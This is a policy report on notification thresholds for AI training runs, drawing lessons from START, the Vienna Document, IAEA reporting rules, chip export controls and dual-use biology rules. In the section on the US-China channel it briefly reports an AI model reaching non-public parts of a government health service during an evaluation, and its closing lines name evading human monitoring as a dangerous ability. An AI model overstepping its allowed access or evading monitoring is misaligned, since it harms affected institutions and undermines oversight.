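START I defined the baseline more carefully. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Definitions Annex* compares a missile with every type a side has declared before. New START, the 2010 treaty that replaced START I, kept that approach and shortened the list.

| | SALT II | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages or propellant | any change | any change | any change |
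| Length | more than 5% | 10% or more, for the first stage or for the missile without its front section | more than 3%, for the same two lengths |
| Diameter | more than 5% | 5% or more, first stage | more than 3%, first stage |
| Launch weight | more than 5% | 10% or more | not used |
| Throw-weight | more than 5% | an increase of 21% or more, together with a 5% change in first-stage length | not used |

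Under START I, extra throw-weight alone did not make a missile new. A missile could carry 50% more than an earlier type and still count as a modification if its first stage was only 3% longer and it met none of the treaty's other criteria for a new type. A claim about performance also needed a physical difference that inspectors could measure. New START dropped the launch-weight and throw-weight criteria and tightened the limits on dimensions, which are easier to check.

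The baseline also made it harder to develop a new missile in small steps. If one modification makes a missile 9% longer than the declared type, and a second makes it 9% longer again, the result is almost 19% longer than the declared type and counts as new. A rule that compared each version only with the one before would have missed this cumulative change. A fixed reference model would protect a rule on AI architecture in the same way.

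START I also dealt with the secrecy that had prolonged the SS-25 dispute. Each side had to broadcast its test data, mostly without encoding it, and give the other side recordings. The treaty listed the SS-25 as an existing type, which ended the dispute for practical purposes.

Negotiators also guarded against deliberately weak tests. The U.S. State Department's *Throw-Weight Protocol* required the demonstrated throw-weight of a new ICBM to be at least the most it could theoretically carry over 11,000 kilometres. If a missile could carry 1,200 kilograms that far, testing it with 900 would not lower its official figure. The first seven flights normally did not count, which gave engineers some freedom to experiment. They did count if one of them carried more than any later flight by over 20% or 250 kilograms, whichever was less, so a side could not do its heaviest test early and have it ignored.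 AI evaluators have a similar problem when developers test a model half-heartedly, but they have no formula for the model's best possible performance.

Calling a missile new affected how many warheads it counted as carrying, regardless of how many were on board. For most new types with several warheads, negotiators set the minimum by dividing 40% of the throw-weight by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on that type and rounding down. A missile with a throw-weight of 4,000 kilograms and 300-kilogram warheads would count as carrying at least five. The drafters could not write a formula for a design that nobody had thought of yet. If the front section had a "fundamentally new design", the joint commission had to decide whether the formula applied, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *START I Treaty*.

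START I required regular reporting in addition to defining a new type of missile. The parties updated all their data every six months and reported individual changes within five days. The notice forms in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 1 to Notification Protocol* are numbered into the eighties and include one for each flight test. If one side misclassified a missile, it still had to report where the missile was and when it flew. A standing duty to report would give AI regulators a similar chance to catch a training run that its developer had misclassified.

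New START required notice within 48 hours when a missile left the factory, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, after the United States had accused it of refusing inspections. The United States withheld most of its own notices from that June. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *New START*, and the duty to declare new types of missile ended with it. President Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to the numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same. That offer would not have restored inspections, so each side would have had to rely mainly on its own intelligence to notice a new type.

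### Exercises with 9,000 troops

The Vienna Document, a set of military transparency rules for the states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, requires notice of military exercises based on their size, not on whether they are new. A state must give 42 days' notice of an exercise that involves at least 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces. It must normally also invite observers if the exercise involves at least 13,000 troops.

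The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 set the threshold for notifying other states of a military exercise at 25,000 troops, with 21 days' notice. The Stockholm Document of 1986 lowered it to 13,000 and lengthened the notice to 42 days, and the threshold fell again to 9,000 in 1992. Governments accepted more intrusive rules as they got used to milder ones, which is an argument for starting AI notices with a high threshold, provided somebody has the authority to lower it.

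Troop thresholds, like compute thresholds, can lead to complaints that one large activity was split into smaller ones. Troops count towards the same exercise if they take part under a single operational command, so five separately commanded exercises with 8,900 troops each would involve 44,500 people without requiring notice. In 2017, Russia and Belarus declared about 12,700 troops for their joint exercise Zapad, just below the level at which they would have had to admit observers. Germany's defence minister expected more than 100,000. Much of the disagreement was about which simultaneous drills across Russia belonged to Zapad, and outsiders could not prove a common command. AI regulators would have the same difficulty deciding whether several jobs at different data centres are one run, although shared weights leave better evidence than shared military plans.

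A second weakness is that if troops get no advance warning of an exercise, the state doesn't have to give notice until the exercise starts. This exemption lets armies test their readiness, but leaders can plan a surprise exercise for months without telling the soldiers. In February 2014, Russia ordered a snap drill of about 150,000 troops while its forces were moving to seize Crimea. An exemption for urgent or unplanned training runs would invite the same abuse.

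Other states can inspect, but each country has to accept only three such inspections a year. They can also ask about unusual military activity and expect an answer within 48 hours. Ukraine did this in February 2022, as Russian troops gathered on its borders, and Russia did not give the explanation Ukraine asked for. Russia invaded less than two weeks later. Other governments could still learn something from the refusal, but by then they had satellite pictures of the troops. They would have much less evidence if a developer refused to explain an unusual training run.

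### Notice before a nuclear plant has any fuel

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Code 3.1 of its detailed arrangements with each state sets the deadline for reporting a new facility. Originally, a government normally had to supply the design at least 180 days before nuclear material first arrived. This gave inspectors time to prepare their measurements, and the drafters assumed that a plant without nuclear material posed little danger.

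After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered how much of Iraq's nuclear programme they had missed. In 1992, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency changed its rule on when governments must report new nuclear facilities. Governments now have to provide preliminary design information once they decide to build a facility or authorise its construction, whichever comes first.

The difference between the two rules mattered in Iran's case. An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Iran maintained that it had not yet been required to declare the plant, because there was no nuclear material inside. In 2003 Iran became the last state with significant nuclear activities to accept the new rule, but in March 2007 it announced that it was returning to the old one. The IAEA replied that a state cannot change these arrangements on its own.

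In September 2009, Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, built inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran said it had decided in the second half of 2007 to build the plant and expected to start it up in 2011. The new rule therefore required notice in 2007, while the old one didn't require it until mid-2010 at the earliest. Iran and the agency agreed on what the plant was but disagreed about which deadline applied. Iran followed the new rule again under the 2015 nuclear deal, then stopped in February 2021.

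The original Code 3.1 resembles a rule that requires notice of an AI model shortly before its release. The 1992 change required notice when a government decides to build a plant. A company's decision to train a model can be harder to date, since a team may spend weeks on small experiments that gradually turn into a large run. An AI rule would need to tie notice to a documented event, such as the approval of a budget or the reservation of a block of chips.

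### Launches that need not be new

The simplest of these agreements, and one of the most durable, has since 1988 required the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, to notify each other of every ICBM or SLBM launch at least 24 hours ahead. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. It stays valid for four days, so a short weather delay doesn't require a second notice. The rule covers both new designs and forty-year-old missiles on routine tests, because a radar operator who sees a missile rising can't tell what it is for.

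The Hague Code of Conduct calls for advance notice of launches of both ballistic missiles and space rockets. More than 140 states have joined it since 2002, but China has not. The code is a political commitment with no inspectors, and it sets no minimum period of notice.

Neither agreement requires a definition of a new missile, so neither has led to a dispute like the one over the SS-25. They also require governments to share little that a rival could exploit. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement, which has no expiry date. Governments seem more willing to continue a duty that protects them from accidental war than one that mainly helps the other side count their weapons.

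Even a correct notice can fail to reach the people who need it. In January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. It had notified Russia weeks before, but the message never reached the radar operators, who saw what looked like a missile launched from an American submarine. President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before they established that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

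A duty to announce every training run above a certain size would work much like a duty to announce missile launches. The notice would reveal little about the model, just as a launch notice does not reveal what is inside the missile. The comparison is limited, though, because a rival government can detect an unannounced missile launch within minutes, while an unannounced training run may never be discovered.

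### From missiles to software

Size predicts a missile's capabilities better than a model's. A rocket that is 5% longer than its predecessor cannot carry ten times the load. But OpenAI's o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o at nearly the same pretraining loss, so under a list of external measurements it could have counted as a minor modification. A START-style list for AI would therefore need an equivalent of "type of propellant", a change that makes a model count as new however little its measurements differ. Feeding vectors instead of words back into the model is a plausible candidate.

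Treaty parties could also alter equipment to make a difference visible. SALT II gave the Soviet Union six months to alter 31 Myasishchev tanker aircraft so that observers could see they were unable to serve as bombers. A developer cannot alter a model's weights so that a satellite can see the model lacks some ability. The closest substitute is probably to build a data centre without the fast connections between chips that large training runs need, which inspectors could confirm on site.

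Old and new versions are easier to compare for AI models than for missiles. When the superpowers argued over the SS-13, it was an old missile in Soviet silos, and American analysts could not weigh it. A developer can keep an exact copy of every model on its list, with a hash to prove that nobody has changed it. If a dispute arises five years later over whether a new model is different, testers can run both on the same questions. This works only if the developer is required to keep the old copies, and it can't help when notice is due before the new model exists.

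The pace of AI development is a bigger problem. A missile programme might take 25 launches over several years to settle a design, while an AI agent can run 2,000 experiments in far less time. The SS-25 dispute was still unresolved more than three years after the first test. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, they become 64 times larger in three years, and the disputed model would be obsolete before diplomats settled the question. An AI treaty would need a provisional rule for runs whose newness is in dispute. Treating such a run as new until the parties agree otherwise would impose little burden if the developer only had to send a notice, but a very heavy one if it had to stop the run.

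The parties to these treaties also owned the weapons they declared. The American government knew how long its own missiles were, but it can know what an AI company is planning only if the company tells it. A state that promises to notify another state about training runs would first need a law requiring companies to report them. It would also pass on a private company's secrets, possibly to a government that wants to help that company's competitors.

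### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a direct line for AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the American proposal on 20 September, before President Xi's visit to Washington, and called it a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of the same trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

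The published terms are very short. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the countries agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (SI stands for "super intelligence"). The Chinese version says "AI incidents". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirms the channel and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a further round in November. A week later, Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026) still described the system as something Washington was going to propose. The leaders had apparently agreed to a channel before their officials had worked out how to use it.

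According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the line would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents, and that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that nobody had said publicly who would staff the line, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after a warning. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's concern, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

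Nothing the two governments have published extends the channel to planned training runs. Incidents can be reported only after they happen, and Bessent spoke of incidents involving a country's models, which suggests models that already exist. One government could still learn about the other country's training run if something went wrong during it. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. If a Chinese model did something similar to an American agency, a warning might reveal to Washington that the model was in training.

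EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) describes a planned exchange of testing methods, separate from the alert line. The exchange comes closer than the line to notice before release, but two governments can compare how they test models without saying which models they are about to train. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that cooperation could start with limited, non-sensitive technical information, and warns that distrust may hold back even that.

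A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union required both kinds of notice. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of a nuclear accident that could risk war, and to give advance notice of planned missile launches that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. They did not extend the duty of advance notice to all ICBM and SLBM launches until 1988. China also accepted advance notice of launches in a 2009 agreement with Russia, so Beijing is already familiar with the idea of announcing a sensitive event beforehand.

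Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Routine notices of large runs could help build it, since officials would use the channel between them regularly and find out early if nobody was answering. By late November there was little sign of this. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that, at a summit in Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while President Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. A promise between the two governments to announce runs above a certain size would not be global regulation. But Washington would first have to find out about the runs itself, and companies have had no general legal duty to report them in advance since Trump revoked Biden's order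 in January 2025.

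## How export controls and biological research rules draw the line

In the 1990s, long before anyone applied a similar test to AI training, the US Commerce Department required licences to export computers above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A limit on speed differs from a limit on the total operations in a training run, but both go out of date as hardware improves.

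### A limit that rose 27-fold

In January 1996, Commerce sorted the world into four tiers. Tier 3 contained about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. A civilian buyer there could have a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, while a military buyer could have only 2,000. The civilian limit then rose five times:

| Announced | Civilian limit in Tier 3 (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
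| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Over six years the limit doubled every 15 months on average, but officials kept it unchanged for three and a half years and then raised it five times in 30 months.

GAO, which audits for Congress, thought the reasoning was poor. *Export Controls* (1998) traced the 1996 decision to a Stanford University study that lacked evidence for its main conclusion, that such computers had become uncontrollable, and didn't assess what countries of concern could do with them. After the change, the number of licences issued fell from 395 a year, and GAO (1998) recorded that 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. GAO's later report on the 2002 increase found that the official justification dealt mainly with which computers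 were already available. GAO made a similar complaint in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006).

Availability is a sensible criterion for export controls, since a ban on something everyone sells achieves little. But it is not evidence that the machines below the new limit are harmless. A regulator who raises an AI threshold because more companies have reached it would be using the same kind of argument.

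### Three years of notices

The defence authorization law for fiscal 1998 added a notification duty very similar to those proposed for training runs. An exporter planning to sell a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country had to notify Commerce first, even if the sale needed no licence. Commerce passed the notice to other departments, and if any of them objected within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a licence.

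GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) counted 938 proposed exports between February 1998 and March 1999, more than two a day, most of which did not require a licence. Commerce later estimated that a notice took 15 minutes to complete, so the burden on exporters was small, but officials read many notices about ordinary sales.

Congress had also made the notice threshold slow to change by requiring the President to report to it and then wait 180 days. The threshold stayed at 2,000 MTOPS until January 2000, by which time Apple was selling a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, that exceeded it. The duty to give notice for Tier 3 lasted just over three years, ending on 20 March 2001 according to *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls.

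The law also required checks after delivery. GAO reviewed these checks and reported that all 104 completed visits were favourable, but another 286 exports awaited verification, nearly two-thirds of them in China. One unfinished check had found that two computers might have gone to a military user. Even a successful visit mostly confirmed where a computer was, and the inspector couldn't tell what it had calculated before the visit.

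### Linked machines and a new unit

A buyer could get more speed than the limit allowed by connecting several smaller computers. Twenty 5,000-MTOPS machines have a combined rating of 100,000 MTOPS, more than three times the August 2000 limit, though some of that speed is lost in communication between them. In December 2000, GAO called the control system ineffective because it applied the limit to each computer separately. GAO also considered MTOPS an outdated measure.

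Commerce replaced the measure in April 2006. BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put into American law a formula that the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, had agreed the previous December. The new unit was the weighted teraFLOPS (WT):

adjusted peak performance = sum of (weight × trillions of 64-bit operations per second)

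Each processor's speed was multiplied by 0.9 if it was a vector processor, which applies one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 otherwise. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT). A computer with ordinary processors totalling 2 trillion operations per second scored 0.6 WT and stayed below the limit, while a vector machine half as fast scored 0.9 WT and needed a licence. The weights made the figure a better guide to useful performance, but buyers could still link machines after the sale.

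The limit kept rising in the new unit and reached 12.5 WT in 2016, almost 17 times the original figure. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) notes that the President sent Congress a report on that increase, as the 1998 law required. The duty to justify a change therefore still applied after the notices had ended and their unit had been replaced.

### The A800, the H800 and the H20

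A count of 64-bit operations suits simulations of weather or nuclear explosions. AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so BIS needed another measure when it restricted AI chips in October 2022. It multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers used. The result is now called total processing performance (TPP). Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992.

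Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The rule included the second condition because large training runs need chips that share results quickly. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with slower connections. The H800, a similarly modified version of the H100, followed in 2023.

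The October 2023 rule dropped connection speed as a criterion. It covered any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres.

| Chip | TPP | Connection speed (GB/s) | Performance density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
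|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | licence | licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | no licence | licence |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | licence | licence |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | no licence | licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | not yet on sale | no licence |

The density limit addresses the old problem of buyers linking machines to get around a limit on each one. Suppose Nvidia had cut the H100 design into quarters and sold each as a separate chip. Each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the main limit, and a buyer could join four of them. But each quarter would still have a density of 19.4, so it would need a licence.

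BIS also set a lower band for less powerful data-centre chips, covering those with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could send many of these chips to China if they notified BIS 25 days ahead and BIS did not ask for a licence. Nvidia's H20 was a full-sized chip with most of its processing power switched off. Its TPP was 1.3% below 2,400 and its density was 9% below 3.2, so exporters did not have to notify BIS.

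By that time Chinese companies had bought many H800s, and Nvidia had broken no rule by selling them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. The chips' slower connections did not prevent a run of that size, although DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to compensate for them.

The H20 was weak at training but had faster memory than the H100, which helps a model answer questions. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to export the H20 and any chip matching its memory speed, its connection speed or a combination of the two. BIS had dropped connection speed as a criterion 18 months earlier.

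Policy then loosened for stronger chips. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes a January 2026 rule that moved chips such as the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters had to meet several conditions, including third-party testing in the United States and safeguards on remote access. The rule set a ceiling of 21,000 TPP and added a ceiling on memory speed. Three years after the first AI chip rule, officials had tried four physical measures: processing, connection speed, density and memory speed. Each measures a real property of a chip, but a designer could adjust any of them for one market.

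### The control on model weights

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration applied the AI training threshold to exports. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* summarises the rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. A company would have needed a licence to export a closed model's weights to many countries if the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Openly published weights were exempt, and so were the weights of closed models weaker than the best open one.

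That last exemption tied the control to the models anyone could already download, so the government would not have had to amend the rule each time open models improved. But someone would have had to decide which of two models was weaker, and the rule gave less guidance on that than on how to count operations.

Companies generally had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally removed the weight control in November 2026. Like the reporting duty in Biden's 2023 order, the control ended for political reasons before anyone could test its threshold.

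### China's draft list

China published its own draft definitions on 16 October 2026. A joint notice from China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of restricted and prohibited exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

The criteria for large models mix three kinds of trigger. According to Rong (2026), in *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, core large-model technology is restricted if the model meets any one of these:

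- it took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its ability is world-leading, meaning in the global top ten.

A developer could avoid the second condition by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters, but the top-ten condition would still apply to a very capable model. Rong's example is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten. A ranking depends on the tests used, and a company can drop out of the top ten because its rivals release higher-scoring models. These problems are tolerable for export rules, which apply once the model exists, but not for a notice required before training.

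Chan (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that the draft would also prohibit exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data. This condition does not depend on size, and the developer knows before training starts whether a model meets it.

The agent criteria are much more detailed. Rong lists three alternatives, and meeting one is enough:

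1. The agent can break a goal into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with 80% accuracy in the breakdown and 90% success on the subtasks.
2. At least 60 agents can work together at once, with 85% consistency, in no more than twice the time one agent takes.
3. The agent can use at least 200 outside tools, choosing the right one 90% of the time and succeeding 90% of the time when it combines three or more.

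These thresholds are less precise than they look, because much depends on what counts as a subtask. The first is also fairly low. If each of 20 subtasks succeeds independently 90% of the time, the agent completes the whole chain only about 12% of the time, and leading agents already finish software jobs that take a person a day. The ministry seems to expect such problems, since its spokesperson promised in an interview with CCTV News (2026) to remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced.

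The controls cover less than the criteria suggest. In *Ministry of Commerce Explains the Catalogue Revision* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a spokesperson says they apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad counts, but letting foreigners use it through an app or a programming interface does not. Technology already in the public domain is exempt, so Rong expects little effect on the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, which both exceed 2 trillion parameters. ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds 2 trillion parameters, but it is closed and therefore not exempt. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that state media soon said both companies could keep operating abroad.

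While the ministries consider comments, exporters must register before transferring any listed technology. They give the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price, and can list several technologies for one recipient on a single form. The announcement does not require them to wait for a response, so registration is a notification rather than a request for approval. Beijing learns about deals this way but not about training, so a Chinese company could train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP and have nothing to register if it kept the model in China.

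### Renting chips from abroad

American chip controls first depended on a chip's destination. Chinese companies could get around that through subsidiaries in other countries, so in November 2023 BIS began requiring licences for exports to companies headquartered in China, wherever they received the chips. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes guidance from May 2026 reminding exporters that this requirement still applied. Chinese companies could still rent chips owned by others.

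BIS (2026) says the rule of 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP in total.

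At 15,832 each, that is about 758 H100s, a small cluster by current standards. At 40% of top speed, they would take 38 days to do 10²⁴ FLOP and more than a year to reach the EU's 10²⁵. The American threshold limits the rate of computing but not its duration, so a customer willing to wait can still do a substantial training run below it.

BIS seems to have learned from its experience with linked computers, because the total covers "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. A company with three such sites of 400 H100s each would exceed the limit. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The next argument will be over which sites count as linked, since two sites can share a good deal of work without operating as a unified whole.

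The rule still applies after chips are sold. If a data centre bought them for other customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, the change of use needs a licence. Centres that were already doing this have 90 days to get one. An equivalent clause for training runs would apply when a developer extends a small declared run into a large one.

### What the exporter knew

The word "knows" in the remote-access rule comes from an older kind of control, which lawyers call a catch-all. Since the early 1990s, American exporters have needed a licence for almost any item, even an ordinary one, if they know it will help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. When the computer notices ended in 2001, the BIS guidance kept the catch-all, which applies if an exporter knows, has "reason to know", or hears from BIS that a particular sale is a problem.

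Knowledge here includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from an exporter's deliberate failure to ask. Otherwise the rule would reward exporters for staying ignorant. The 17 computers in Russia illustrate the rule's purpose, because their speed mattered less than the fact that the buyer designed nuclear weapons.

A catch-all rule for AI could require a notice whenever a developer knows, or has reason to know, that a run may produce some listed ability, regardless of how much compute the run uses. It would cover a small run with a worrying purpose. But it would do little to catch abilities the developer didn't expect, and a regulator would need the developer's internal messages to prove what the developer knew.

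The third condition, receiving a letter from BIS, may be the most useful for notices. The government used such letters to restrict the A100 and H100 in August 2022, weeks before the formal rule, and the H20 in 2025. A regulator with the same power could write to the ten or so leading developers and ask for notice of a new kind of run. This would avoid waiting for a legislature, but it would leave out any company the regulator hasn't thought of.

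Export controls use the phrase "specially designed" to cover accessories and components. Exporters argued for decades about what it meant. A definition in force since October 2013 first covers items whose development gave them properties "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance, and parts made for use with a controlled item. It then excludes several groups, such as ordinary screws and parts equivalent to ones already used in uncontrolled products.

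The phrase "specially designed" suits equipment with one purpose. A model trained on virus genomes to predict which mutations evade immunity might well count as specially designed. A frontier model that learned the same biology from general text probably would not, because nobody designed it for biology in particular. Since the frontier model may be more dangerous, "specially designed" is a poor trigger for general-purpose AI, though it could help with the narrow biological models that compute thresholds tend to miss.

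### Experiments defined by their results

Biologists have the longest experience with a trigger based on what research is expected to produce. American policy on dual-use research, which could do good or serious harm, began in March 2012 with one list of 15 dangerous microbes and toxins and another of seven kinds of result. An experiment needed review if it involved a microbe or toxin on the first list and might produce a result on the second, such as a germ that spreads more easily or resists drugs. Rules for universities followed in 2014 and covered research that produces, aims to produce, or "can be reasonably anticipated" to produce a listed result.

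The policy's list of microbes included no coronaviruses, so when COVID-19 arrived, research on the virus that causes it was not covered. Separate rules from 2017 covered enhanced pandemic pathogens, but only for research that a federal health agency was considering for funding.

A new policy of May 2024 merged the two systems and greatly widened the range of microbes. It has two categories:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
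|---|---|---|
| Covers | a long list of dangerous microbes and toxins | pathogens that could cause a pandemic, including modified ones |
| Results that matter | nine, such as greater virulence, a wider range of hosts, or evading detection | four, such as spreading more easily among people, or recreating an extinct virus |
| Who reviews | the institution, with the funding agency | the institution, then the funding agency and its department |

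The scientist in charge first assesses whether an experiment is likely to produce a listed result. A committee at the institution then confirms or corrects that assessment and informs the funding agency. If an experiment unexpectedly produces a listed result, the scientist has to report that as well, so a case missed beforehand can still be caught.

The 2024 policy finally defined "reasonably anticipated". A result qualifies if people with relevant expertise would generally expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will happen, but results that are technically possible but highly unlikely don't count. A notification trigger for AI could copy the threshold, which is well below "more likely than not". It could also copy the reliance on what experts in general would expect, which keeps a scientist from escaping review by being personally optimistic. The policy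 gives no percentage, so reviewers may disagree about whether a 3% chance is trivial.

On 5 May 2025, one day before the 2024 policy took effect, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the policy. The deadline passed in early September 2025 without a replacement, so universities had to work with both the 2024 policy and the pause.

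The order covers research that could have significant consequences for society and that "seeks or achieves" one of seven results. This test differs from the 2024 wording, "reasonably anticipated", when a team foresees a result it isn't seeking. Suppose a team alters a virus to study how it enters cells, and most experts would expect a 20% chance that it becomes more transmissible. Under the 2024 wording, the team needs a review before starting. Under the order's wording, the experiment arguably isn't covered until the virus has become more transmissible. Under a similar rule for AI, a company that trained a customer service model and expected, without wanting, better hacking skills arguably wouldn't be covered until the model had them.

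### When reviewers disagree

In October 2022, researchers at Boston University described a virus they had made by putting the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto the original COVID-19 virus. It killed 80% of the infected mice. The university and the city's health commission had approved the work. An official at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which had funded some of the team's research, said the team should have discussed the work with the institute first, but the university replied that it had no duty to do so.

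Much of the dispute was about the baseline. The new virus was far more lethal than Omicron, which gave the same mice only mild disease, but less lethal than the original virus, which killed all of them. A developer that merges two models could likewise choose which one to use as the baseline.

GAO warned in January 2023 that the health department had no standard for what was "reasonably anticipated", so researchers and agencies could interpret the phrase inconsistently. Only a handful of projects had reached the department for review since 2017. That may be because dangerous work was rare or because institutions seldom referred it, and it is impossible to tell which from the number alone.

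Even a single panel can change its mind. In late 2011 the government's advisory board on biosecurity recommended that two journals leave key details out of papers on bird flu that could spread between ferrets. In March 2012, after seeing revised versions and hearing more from the scientists, it voted unanimously to support publishing one paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing the other. The members disagreed about the second paper even though they were judging completed experiments, and people forecasting an experiment's result have less evidence than that.

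These cases show that reviewers disagree but not how often. To measure that properly, researchers could send the same 50 proposals to 20 institutions and compare their decisions. AI regulators could likewise send developers descriptions of past training runs and ask which ones they would notify others about. If most developers would pick the same runs, the definition is clear enough to use.

### What has lasted

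Connection speed lasted 13 months as an export-control criterion for AI chips, from October 2022 to November 2023, because Nvidia could change it cheaply and still sell a useful product. The limits on computer performance worked better only because officials kept updating the figures. When Congress slowed those updates, as it did for the notice threshold, an ordinary desktop computer exceeded the threshold.

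The catch-all has been in force for more than three decades. It depends on what the exporter knows about the buyer and the use, so faster hardware doesn't make it outdated. But it is the hardest of these rules to plan around or enforce. Governments use it alongside numerical thresholds, as BIS did in the remote-access rule, where most companies can see from the threshold that the rule doesn't apply to them.

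In biology, the lists of results have lasted much better than the lists of microbes. The seven results in the 2025 order are nearly the same as the seven from 2012, though two policies came and went in between. People worried about a more transmissible virus then and will continue to. The rules did keep changing on who had to foresee a result and how sure they had to be. AI has no equally settled list, but some entries seem likely to last, such as helping to make a pathogen, breaking into computer networks and evading human monitoring.
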